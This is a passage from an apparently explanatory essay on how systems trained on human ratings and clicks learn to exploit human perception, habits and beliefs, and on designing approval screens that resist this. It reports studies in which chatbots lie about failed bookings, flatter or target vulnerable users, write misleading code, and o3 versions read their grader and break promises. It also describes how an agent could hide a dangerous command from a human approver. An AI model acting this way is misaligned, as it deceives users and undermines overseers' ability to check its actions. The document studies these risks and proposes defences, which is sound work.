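The model the adversary trains against has to resemble people. An adversary trained against a standard formula for learning from rewards steered that formula to the target 73% of the time, but steered the model of humans there only 58% of the time. Similarly, in Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, a fixed reward schedule produced 64% target choices when it was designed for the right model of the chooser and 53% when it was designed for the wrong one. A rule of thumb that puts the target's rewards first and the other option's last did better than the wrong-model schedule, at 55%.

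People can also design such tricks themselves. Dan and Loewenstein turned their task into a competition, and *Behind RaCaS* describes an entry that two neuroscientists built on a hunch that people like patterns they can predict. It rewarded people for choosing the target at regular, slowly lengthening intervals, and broke the pattern when they strayed. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the trained adversary's figure, though with a different sample. According to its designers, the entry beat every other one, but *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) concludes that designs based on quantitative models did best. The two accounts may differ because the competition had separate tracks for fixed and adaptive schedules. Either way, the trained adversary reached about 70% without anyone giving it a theory of human psychology.

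### Timing and trust

The second experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues tested an error closer to a slip. People saw 350 shapes in a row. They had to press the space bar for nine in ten of them, such as an orange circle, and hold back for the rest, such as a blue triangle. The adversary could decide only when the rare shapes appeared, and it received no information about how the person was doing. Its learner model was trained on data from 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order.

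The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. That is 23% more, but only about one extra error per 160 shapes. The researchers left out anyone who made 32 or more errors, so the result applies to people who were paying reasonable attention.

The adversary placed more of the rare shapes late in the task, when people were more likely to press by mistake. It still spread them out, probably because a cluster would have made people more careful. An agent that asks permission for a dangerous command after 50 harmless ones would benefit from the same timing. The experiment shows that an optimiser can discover this timing from a model of human responses, although the gain here was small.

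The third experiment was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person receives 20 units of money and can invest some of it with a partner. The investment triples, and the partner decides how much to return. The adversary played the partner. One version, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Another version, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, narrowed the gap between them. For instance, if someone invested ten units, it returned about 30% of the tripled 30, which left both players with about 20. The first version exploited people's trust, and because trust is a reason people act on, this also differs from exploiting a low-level weakness.

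### Small changes to pictures

Pictures allow a more direct test of perception. A vision network assigns each picture a probability of being, for example, a truck. Software can calculate whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise that probability, and then adjust all the pixels at once. The network may then label a picture of a bear as a truck while people still see a bear. Nobody can run this calculation on a human brain, but a change that fools many different networks might also influence people.

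Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this with 38 people. They designed the changes to fool ten networks at once, some with an added layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns to interrupt the brain's processing of it. People chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog".

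People made more mistakes on the altered pictures, but any visual noise might cause that, so the researchers also tried flipping each pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped pattern was just as strong but no longer lined up with the picture, and people made fewer mistakes. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane that had been altered towards "dog". They picked the intended answer significantly more than half the time, which noise alone can't explain. The changes were fairly large, up to 40 of 255 brightness levels, and people with unlimited time were generally not fooled.

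Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used smaller changes, of between 2 and 16 levels. In three experiments, each with almost 400 people, participants saw two nearly identical versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Each experiment ruled out a different alternative explanation:

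- In the first, both pictures showed a cat, and the researchers had altered one to look more cat-like to the networks and the other less. The question was natural, but people might simply have preferred the sharper picture.
- In the second, the picture showed something else. One version had changes towards "cat", and the other had the same changes flipped left to right. This matched the strength of the noise, though one version could still look more distorted.
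- In the third, one version had changes towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People answered differently depending on which of the two they had to look for, so they can't have been choosing only by sharpness or distortion. The drawback was the odd question, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

People leaned towards the networks' answer by about 3 to 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. Even changes of two levels had a reliable but tiny effect. In the third experiment, people gave the expected answer 52% of the time, while a network not used to design the changes gave it 85% of the time.

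The bias appears because both versions show the same omelette, so the obvious content gives no reason to choose either. When people only had to name what was in a single picture, they made few errors, even with changes of 16 levels. As with button colours, a small push matters most when a choice is evenly balanced. In the Bradley–Terry model, a push that moves an even split to 55% would lower a 99% chance of the answer "omelette" only to 98.8%. People who rate image generators may compare two pictures made from the same instructions, and if the pictures are equally good, a faint pattern could decide some of their votes.

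### Better models of human vision

Much larger effects are possible with networks that resemble human vision more closely. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used "robustified" networks, which had learned to resist small changes by training on pictures designed to fool them. The changes that still fool such a network are also meaningful to people.

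People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and sorted it into one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. When the pictures had been changed using robustified networks, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Equally large changes made using an ordinary network did not steer people toward the target category. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

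These changes were clearly visible. They averaged roughly 20 of 255 levels per colour value, about a quarter of the typical difference between two unrelated photographs. Random changes of the same size barely affect people, so the network had found an unusually effective way to change what they saw. But it may have done so by drawing a faint dog over the original picture, in which case people were correct to report seeing a dog. The result would then demonstrate efficient drawing more than a flaw in human vision.

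The same group later recorded neurons in three macaques, fitted a vision model to the recordings overnight and used it to alter new pictures (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*). The next day, nearly imperceptible changes to the pictures strongly raised the activity of the neurons the researchers had chosen, with much smaller effects on nearby ones. The experiments didn't measure the monkeys' choices, so they don't show that the monkeys saw anything different. The model also predicted that no single pattern would work on every picture, so an image generator would need to tailor the changes to each output.

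Models of individuals could make tricks more precise. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 18 people each identified about 500 ambiguous handwritten digits. The researchers fitted a model to each person, then generated new digits that one member of a pair should read as, say, a 3 and the other as a 7. The pair's answers split between the two intended digits only about 3% more often than before, but when they did split, they went in the intended direction about 12% more often. The gain was modest and the digits were ambiguous anyway, but the result suggests how a system could use a trick that works in opposite directions on different people. Without individual models, those effects would cancel out in the average.

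The same methods can also help people. *L-WISE* (2024) used a robustified network to choose and enhance pictures for teaching people new visual categories, and the learners became more accurate on ordinary pictures.

### Explanations that steer decisions

Overseers of AI systems usually read text and numbers, and a similar method works on these too. Li and Yin, in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), studied people who make decisions using an AI system's recommendation and a list of scores showing how much each fact or word counted towards it. The four tasks were guessing whether someone earns over $50,000, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, spotting biased text, and spotting toxic text.

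The researchers collected about 4,000 decisions, 15 from each of 272 people, and trained a small network for each task to predict the person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. The networks were right 65% to 79% of the time. Software then adjusted the scores in the explanation until the network predicted the decision the researchers wanted. The recommendation stayed the same, and the scores still had to add up in its favour.

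In one test, the researchers tried to make people's decisions unfair, for example by steering them to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. They measured unfairness in two ways on each of four tasks. In three tasks, the altered explanations made decisions clearly more unfair than standard explanations did on one measure, and there was weaker evidence of the same effect in the fourth. When the researchers instead steered people towards answers more likely to be correct, accuracy rose in three of the four tasks.

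People rated the altered explanations about as useful and transparent as the standard ones, and Li and Yin infer that people generally didn't notice anything wrong. That is plausible, but each person saw only one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with. Misleading scores also work by giving people a bad reason for a decision, so the experiment mostly tests reasoning rather than perception or movement. It matters for AI oversight because the method needed only a few thousand recorded decisions and a mediocre model of the person, without access to the AI system that made the recommendations.

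### The reward model as a simulated person

One can fairly object that these effects are mostly small and come from artificial tasks. People chose between squares for a cent, or said which omelette looked more like a cat, and hardly anyone had a strong reason to get the answer right. The researchers also set out to steer people, whereas a developer who trains a chatbot wants it to give good answers.

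But developers who use RLHF already follow most of the same procedure. They train a policy against a reward model, which simulates a rater, much as the adversary is trained against a learner model, which simulates a player. Even if the developer has good intentions, the policy still gets a higher score for whatever the simulated rater prefers. None of the experiments above used a reward model for chatbot answers, so the comparison rests on the shared structure of the two methods.

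A trick that works on a simulated person may fail on a real one. In the game with two squares, the learner model chose the adversary's target 76.4% of the time and people chose it 70% of the time, so about three quarters of the adversary's advantage over chance carried over. The faintest changes to pictures moved a network's answers 35 points from chance and people's answers 2 points, so only about 6% of the effect carried over. One general cause, according to Dezfouli and colleagues, is that the learner model has seen only ordinary play, and the adversary can push it into unusual situations where it predicts poorly.

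For a reward model, this means adding a term to the earlier formula for an output's score:

S = Q + B + E

Q is still real quality, B is still the part that comes from a human weakness, and E is the reward model's own error. If a policy exploits E, its scores rise but people don't like its outputs any better, which the developer can find out by asking them. If it exploits B, people do choose its outputs more often, so new ratings collected in the same way seem to confirm the improvement.

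A better reward model can therefore make a human weakness matter more. Suppose Q and E both have a standard deviation of 1 and B has one of 0.5, with the same bell curves as before. Picking the best of 16 outputs then gains 1.18 points of quality and 0.29 from the weakness. If the developer retrains the reward model on new ratings until E disappears, both gains rise, to 1.58 and 0.39. Dezfouli and colleagues propose a similar cycle, in which researchers retrain the learner model on people's reactions to the adversary and try again, but they didn't test it.

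The weaknesses a reward model can train a policy to exploit depend on the model's inputs. The learner model takes a person's earlier choices as input, which let the adversary exploit their current habits. A typical reward model for a chatbot scores an answer to a conversation, and has no record of how many answers the rater has already judged that day or where the buttons were. It can learn that raters favour long answers or bold headings, but it can't train a policy to wait until a rater is tired. Training an agent against simulated users that remember the whole session and become less careful as it goes on would remove that limit.

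## What systems optimised for clicks and ratings have learned

Several systems trained or selected on people's responses have learned to exploit weaknesses in those responses. Most influenced what people believed. A few affected vision or attention, and one affected something like habit, but there is no documented case of a system learning to cause slips of the hand.

### A robot hand in front of the camera

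The oldest case comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper that made RLHF practical. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and took three to five seconds to mark the better clip. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The training rewarded behaviour that people were predicted to prefer when watching a flat video. This left a perceptual weakness to exploit, because from a single viewpoint a hand in front of an object can look just like a hand around it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white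 lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

The picture lacked the information the raters needed, so better eyesight would not have helped them. The announcement doesn't give how many people the hand fooled, but a trick that fools nearly everyone is easy to learn. Suppose that 90% of raters prefer a fake grasp to some standard clip, and 50% prefer an undisguised near miss to the same clip. About 17 judgements of each are then enough to tell them apart, by the formula used earlier for approval rates.

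Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless raters by assuming, when they fitted their reward model, a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however obvious the better clip is. This helps with random slips but not with an error most people make in the same direction. They also collected new comparisons throughout training, but new clips of the fake grasp would have fooled people just as the old ones did.

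### Hearts at the end of a chat

Meta trained a chatbot partly on "love" reactions, the hearts that users could give a message by holding a finger on it. Users gave a heart to about one message in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight placed on hearts. All three were also rewarded for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

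| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The chatbot said "bye" more often because users tend to give hearts when ending a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

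The weakness here is closest to habit. Many people give a heart at a certain point in a conversation, as they might wave at the end of a visit. People mean it sincerely, but it is weak evidence of whether the last message was good. Accidental hearts are probably rare, because giving one takes two separate movements.

Saying "bye" can explain only a small part of the 28% increase in hearts. About two more replies in every hundred contained the word. If each received hearts at twice the average rate, the total would rise by about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from a warmer tone, since the replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Some users may simply have preferred a friendlier chatbot, so not all of the increase is necessarily exploitation. But the drop in helpfulness suggests that the friendliness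 made the replies less useful.

The training also raised real users' approval, not just the reward model's score. Across ten other versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which real users gave hearts. A developer who checked the aggressive version against new hearts would have found a real improvement, and would have needed another measure to notice the needless goodbyes.

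### False beliefs

Flattery and lies can earn approval too. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users in four settings:

- In a conversation resembling therapy, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked replies that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
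- Users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they did, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they rated the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

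The chatbot learned these behaviours within a few rounds, even though it had already gone through safety training. In all four settings, the behaviours worked mainly on people's beliefs or emotions. The failed booking resembles the robot hand because in both cases people rated what they were shown and couldn't see what had really happened.

In another test, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and good advice to everyone else, because the text describing each user contained clues about who was vulnerable. A system that can tell people apart can therefore learn a trick that would lose approval if used on everyone. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are safer in this respect. A model usually has no information about the rater who will score its answer, so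 it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original. Adding safety examples to the training data also had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of it.

Williams and colleagues then used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings. But the chatbot was still rewarded for pleasing the user, and it learned to earn that reward more subtly, by steering users away from the trip. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

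The researchers simulated all the users and built in their weaknesses. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn through training to find such weaknesses and target the people who have them, but it can't show how common those people are. The simulated users also read only text and had no vision or movement to exploit, so the chatbot could not have learned visual or motor tricks.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people could judge a model's work. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question to decide which option was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct.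 They could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

For the passages, the reward came from one of two reward models. The first had learned from careful human judgements of similar arguments, and the second from the votes of ordinary chatbot users. Training barely improved the answers, but it made the wrong ones much more convincing. With the first reward model, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% before training to 65.1% after. With the second, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. After training with the first reward model, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers overall, which is worse than guessing at random.

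The participants used the full three minutes both before and after the models' training, so they weren't being lazy. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly 15 minutes to read, so the participants couldn't check most of the text. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. These tactics act on people's beliefs by giving them bad reasons to agree.

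The programming result is harder to classify. The students accepted 47.9% of the model's faulty programs after it was trained, compared with 29.6% before. The trained model's faulty programs were more tangled, so the students had to rely on running tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the student's first test.

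Tangled code can hide an error without giving anyone a reason to approve it, so it is the closest thing in these experiments to a low-level weakness. But training can't have favoured tangled code for confusing people, since no person judged the programs during training. A program earned its reward by passing the two simplest official tests, which stood in for the simple tests students tend to write. The tangled structure probably spread because it happened to occur in programs that passed those tests.

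Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from rewarding answers that looked right, not from optimisation itself.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model that learns to work out what its grader rewards doesn't have to discover every trick separately. In the Apollo Research and OpenAI experiment mentioned earlier, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) measured this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 model. The versions came from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

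A model optimising for its grader's approval usually behaves just like one following its developers' intentions, so it is difficult to measure which goal a model is pursuing. The researchers therefore made the two goals conflict. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

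A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The gap was much smaller for an early version, at 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to follow the grader more on harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the researchers set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less over training.

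The grader in this experiment was an automated process, so no human weakness was involved. But a model with this tendency could combine two pieces of information it already has, that a person will approve its request and that people skim long text. It could then bury a dangerous command on its first attempt, without needing 1.4 million requests to learn that this works. Nobody has observed a model doing that to a human overseer. The versions of o3 sometimes looked for and read the program that graded them, in up to a third of attempts on some tests.

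The course project on Olmo 3 described earlier did not find the same growth in reward-seeking, so the growth may depend on the model or on how much training it gets. The o3 versions were also research checkpoints, not the model OpenAI released.

### Colours and layouts chosen by visitors

The best evidence on visual attention comes from commercial software that redesigns web pages automatically. *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues, 2017) describes one such product, Ascend, which imitates natural selection. A designer lists the parts of a page that may change and the options for each. Ascend shows different combinations to visitors and measures the conversion rate, the share of visitors who do what the site's owner wants. It keeps the best designs, mixes their features, makes a few random changes and tests the new designs.

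In late 2016, a system called Ascend redesigned a search box on a site that helps people find online courses. Nine elements with two to nine options each gave 381,024 possible designs. Over 60 days, the system tried 111 of them in 599,008 interactions with visitors. The original design converted 5.61% of visitors and the best new one 8.22%. Because luck usually makes the best of many noisy results look better than it is, the researchers ran a separate A/B test, which confirmed a gain of 43.5%.

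The best designs had bright backgrounds that made the search box stand out. Miikkulainen and colleagues attribute much of the gain to these colours, which they say drew attention to the box and made it clear what to click. If they are right, an optimiser rewarded only for clicks learned to use colour to attract attention. But the wording changed too, with phrases such as "Get Started" replacing "Request Info", and the test compared whole designs, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from colour. Most of the researchers also worked for the company that sold Ascend.

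The new design helps people who came to find a course and overlooked the search box, so making the box more visible isn't a dark pattern. But the system had no information about whether the change helped anyone, and it would have learned the same colours if the box had signed people up for something they didn't want.

Miikkulainen (2020), in *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation*, recalls that Ascend produced neon colours and strong contrast so often that designers called it "the ugly widget generator". The paper's example, which beat the original by 45%, is probably the same search box, so it shouldn't count as a second success. Ascend's repeated use of the same style is more informative, because it suggests that salience reliably improved results. However, people had put the neon colours on Ascend's list of options, so the system selected them rather than inventing them.

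Ascend usually needs about 2,000 visitors to assess a design. If 4% of them convert, the measured rate has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large improvement like the one above, but an effect as small as that of the greyed-out cookie buttons would usually go undetected. Such systems will tend to find strong visual effects first.

Amazon has used a different algorithm for the same purpose. It tests combinations of images, wording, colours and other elements, and increasingly shows visitors the ones that work. Hill (2018), in *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization*, reports 21% more conversions than the median layout after one week. Comparing it with the best human-designed layout would be a harder test, and the result doesn't show whether the gain came from attention, clearer wording or something else.

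### Image generators and vivid colour

Image generators also produce visual features directly, and developers often tune them with reward models trained on people's choices between pictures. One well-known family of these models is the Human Preference Score (HPS). *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a generator trained on HPS whose pictures shifted towards vibrant backgrounds and striking colours. Its HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but its pictures matched the instructions less well, and many looked unrealistic and over-saturated. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a generator's score on a later version, HPSv2, kept rising even after its pictures became severely over-saturated at around step 160 of training.

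*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking in image generation as a rise in scores while people judge the pictures to be worse. By that definition, extreme saturation exploits an error in the reward model, not a human weakness for bright colours. People comparing two pictures side by side may well favour the more vivid one, and a reward model could learn this from their votes. But a generator trained on that model's scores can then push the colours far beyond anything in those votes.

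The direction of the drift also depends on the reward model. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) reports that HPSv2 favours bright lighting, rich detail and vivid colours, while PickScore, another model trained on people's choices, favours dim lighting, simple composition and muted colours. A third reward model, tested in *Pref-GRPO*, led to an unnaturally dark style. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) found that training sometimes added people nobody had asked for, or made pictures look more like anime. If human eyesight were the main cause, the drifts should be more alike.

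The generator matters as well. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, training with HPSv2 made one model's pictures unnaturally vivid but gave pleasing results with another.

These cases do show how a tiny visual preference can grow. In a common training method called GRPO, the generator makes a group of pictures from the same instructions. Each picture's reward depends on how far its score is above or below the group's average, divided by the spread of the scores. If three pictures score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the best one is 1.22 standard deviations above the average. If they score 0.699, 0.700 and 0.701, the best one is still 1.22 standard deviations above it, so training reinforces it just as strongly. Once all the pictures are about equally good, a trace of extra colour can decide which one scores highest. *Pref-GRPO* identifies this as the reason the training goes wrong, and avoids the problem by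 comparing pictures in pairs instead of using their exact scores.

To measure how much of the drift comes from human preference, researchers could show people the same picture at several levels of saturation and record which level they prefer. They could then check whether the generator stops at that level or goes past it.

### Tricks that models already know

The systems described so far mostly had to discover what earned rewards, but language models that write web pages already use many tricks. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked four models for 1,080 parts of online shops, such as shopping carts, sign-up forms and banners advertising deals. Four annotators with a background in interaction design then checked the parts for dark patterns listed in Gray and colleagues' ontology. They found at least one in 603 of the 1,080, or 55.8%.

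The models did not receive clicks or ratings during this audit, and nobody asked them for dark patterns. A third of the prompts contained business goals, such as maximising sales and the conversion rate, which raised the share of parts with a dark pattern from 52.5% to 68.3%. Most of the additional dark patterns were visual or hid information. When the prompts instead listed user-centred goals, such as clear feedback and consistency, the share was 46.7%, but chance could explain the difference from 52.5%.

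The most common technique was using colour to steer people, often with a red or green button. The annotators recorded 226 cases in which a model did this. The next most common was leaving out information, such as a privacy policy on a form that asks for an email address. In 31 cases, the design gave people no way to undo a step, such as adding an item to the cart.

The 55.8% figure depends on a broad definition. A bright red "buy" button is ordinary shop design, and whether it impairs a free choice depends on what surrounds it. The annotators relied partly on the models' own explanations, including that red would create urgency. Chen and colleagues didn't test the designs on shoppers, so the audit measures how often the models produce recognised patterns, not how often those patterns work. By late 2026, all four models were well behind the best ones.

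Chen and colleagues also conclude that language models steer people visually more often than human designers do, but their comparison is misleading. Interface interference made up 63.2% of the dark patterns in their sample, compared with 5.6% of those that Mathur and colleagues found on real shopping sites. Mathur and colleagues examined only text and could not have detected most visual tricks, so human designers may use colour just as much.

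The models probably learned these designs from existing web pages, although Chen and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation. Whatever the source, the models don't need trial and error to invent a misleading form, and training on clicks could quickly make these tricks more common.

### Could flattery make visual tricks unnecessary?

Most of the language models in these experiments learned to please or mislead people with words. A sceptic could conclude that perceptual tricks will never appear because flattery and false claims are so much easier to learn. This view deserves to be taken seriously because flattery is common in the text that models learn from, so it appears early in training. Flattery can also have a large effect on ratings, and a reward model that reads only text can detect it. Once nearly everyone approves of a response because it flatters them, a brighter heading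 can add very little.

Words can also change what people do. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, instructing Google's Gemini 3 Pro to argue for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. Conversations with the model changed participants' beliefs and behaviour. The model had not been trained on their responses, so the experiments don't show what such training would discover. Using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently make the model more successful, so an optimiser rewarded for results would keep whichever tactics worked rather than simply flatter people more and more.

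The experiments with language models are weak evidence about visual tricks, because the models had no way to use them. When systems controlled what people saw, visual features were among the first things they learned to change. The robot hid the gap between its hand and the object, Ascend made its search box brighter, and the image generators changed their colours. What a system learns seems to depend heavily on what it controls, and language models have only recently begun to draw interfaces for large numbers of people.

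Flattery is also less useful for some kinds of approval. It may please someone rating a chatbot's answer, but a person deciding whether to let an agent delete a folder mostly needs to know what the command does. The agent could gain more in that case by making the command hard to notice or describing it falsely.

Efforts to stop false claims could make visual tricks more rewarding by comparison. In the booking experiment, the filter removed lies and the chatbot learned to discourage users instead. A text filter would have even more trouble with a page where every statement is true but the important one is in small, pale type. It is unknown whether training would lead a system to switch from wording to layout, since Williams and colleagues observed only a switch from one kind of wording to another.

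The sceptic is therefore probably right about chatbots that produce plain text, where flattery and false claims should appear first and cause most of the harm. The sceptic's argument is much weaker for models that design pages or approval screens. Researchers could test it by training a model on real people's clicks, letting it control both the wording and the layout of a page, and removing false statements and flattery during training. If important details became steadily less visible, the model would have learned a perceptual trick without being asked to.

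## Designing the screen on which people approve and rate

The simplest defence against tricks of colour, size and layout is to prevent the model from controlling the display. Other defences protect people from slips and habits, which remain even on a fair screen. All of these defences take time or attention, and some interfere with each other.

### Who draws the screen

Under display control, a program that the agent can't alter draws the approval screen. The program reads the tool, the file and the recipient from the action that is about to run, and shows them in the same places and the same font every time. This also blocks false descriptions, as long as the agent's own account of the action is left off the screen or appears below these facts with a clear label.

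Web browsers already work this way when a site wants to use someone's camera or location. Chrome's *Rethink web permissions* (2025) describes a button that a site can place on its page and style within limits, while the browser controls the text and icon. A version for location arrived in Chrome 144, according to Chrome's *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026). A site can't make this button transparent or shrink it to two pixels. The browser is also supposed to restrict contrast, font size and margins, but matuzo.at's *Introduction to the new HTML element &lt;geolocation&gt;* couldn't confirm that it does.

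After Zoom adopted the camera and microphone version of Chrome's button, failures to switch them on fell by 46.9%. The button therefore helps people who want to grant access, but Chrome's published results offer little evidence about whether it stops people from granting access by mistake.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for AI agents in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They asked 80 volunteers to review requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Each person used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, six of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had built from the full invoices. The auditor was an approved recipient and the file name was ordinary, so the request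 itself looked harmless.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

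The last screen quoted the user's restriction word for word, explained what the action would do given the earlier steps, and linked to the log entries that supported the explanation. The design relies on a separate monitor to record those steps, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Arranging them better may also have helped, but the evidence is uncertain. After adjustment, the difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to look for problems, and people who rarely see an unsafe request would probably miss more. The screen also can't show reviewers any consequence that the monitor misses. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

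Anthropic applied the same principle to the AI model that checks Claude Code's actions. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the checker did worse. People may react differently, but the earlier experiment with altered explanations suggests that explanations can steer them too.

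### Which side, and in what order

Even a fixed program can introduce a bias. Suppose that raters choose the answer on the left 55% of the time when two answers are equally good. If answer A is always on the left, it gains an undeserved lead of 0.2 points, as in the earlier example of slips that favour one side. If the program picks the side at random for each comparison, then

A's share = ½ × 55% + ½ × 45% = 50%

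The bias cancels whatever its cause, even if nobody knew about it.

A strong bias still does harm, because it obscures the raters' judgement. In the Bradley–Terry model, a bias towards the left adds to the score of the left-hand answer. Suppose that answer A really is one point better than answer B. With a bias of 0.2, A wins 76.9% of the time on the left and 69.0% on the right. The average is 72.9%, almost the same as the 73.1% it would win with no bias. With a bias of 2, A wins 95.3% of the time on the left and 26.9% on the right, an average of 61.1%. A is still ahead, but the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to 0.45, so the developer loses more than half of the signal. If the program records which side each answer appeared on, about 780 comparisons between equally good answers are enough to detect a 55% preference for the left.

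Randomizing which side each answer appears on doesn't correct for a preference for long answers or bold type, because those features move with the answer. Random placement also doesn't suit the buttons on an approval screen. In *Race conditions in security dialogs* (2004), the security researcher Jesse Ruderman rejected random button order because it would protect people only half the time. Errors in ratings can cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a single mistaken "allow" can delete a folder. Moving the buttons would probably also cause misclicks by people who expect them to stay put.

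A developer can also shuffle the order in which raters see items, so that one model's outputs don't always arrive when people are tired. An agent's requests are harder to shuffle because each step usually depends on the one before. But the program can prevent a click meant for one request from registering on the next.

### Clicks that arrive too early

Browser makers faced this problem more than 20 years ago. A security dialog that appears while someone is clicking or typing can receive input meant for something else. To prevent this, Firefox kept its "install" button inactive for the first three seconds. Some users thought the delay was meant to make them read the text, and set it to zero. Ruderman noted that advanced users were the most at risk, because they type and double-click faster than they react to something unexpected.

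Mozilla's *Add delay before an action can be taken on a persistent notification*, a 2017 discussion among Firefox's developers, sets out a better design:

- The delay starts when the prompt becomes visible, because nobody can react to it sooner.
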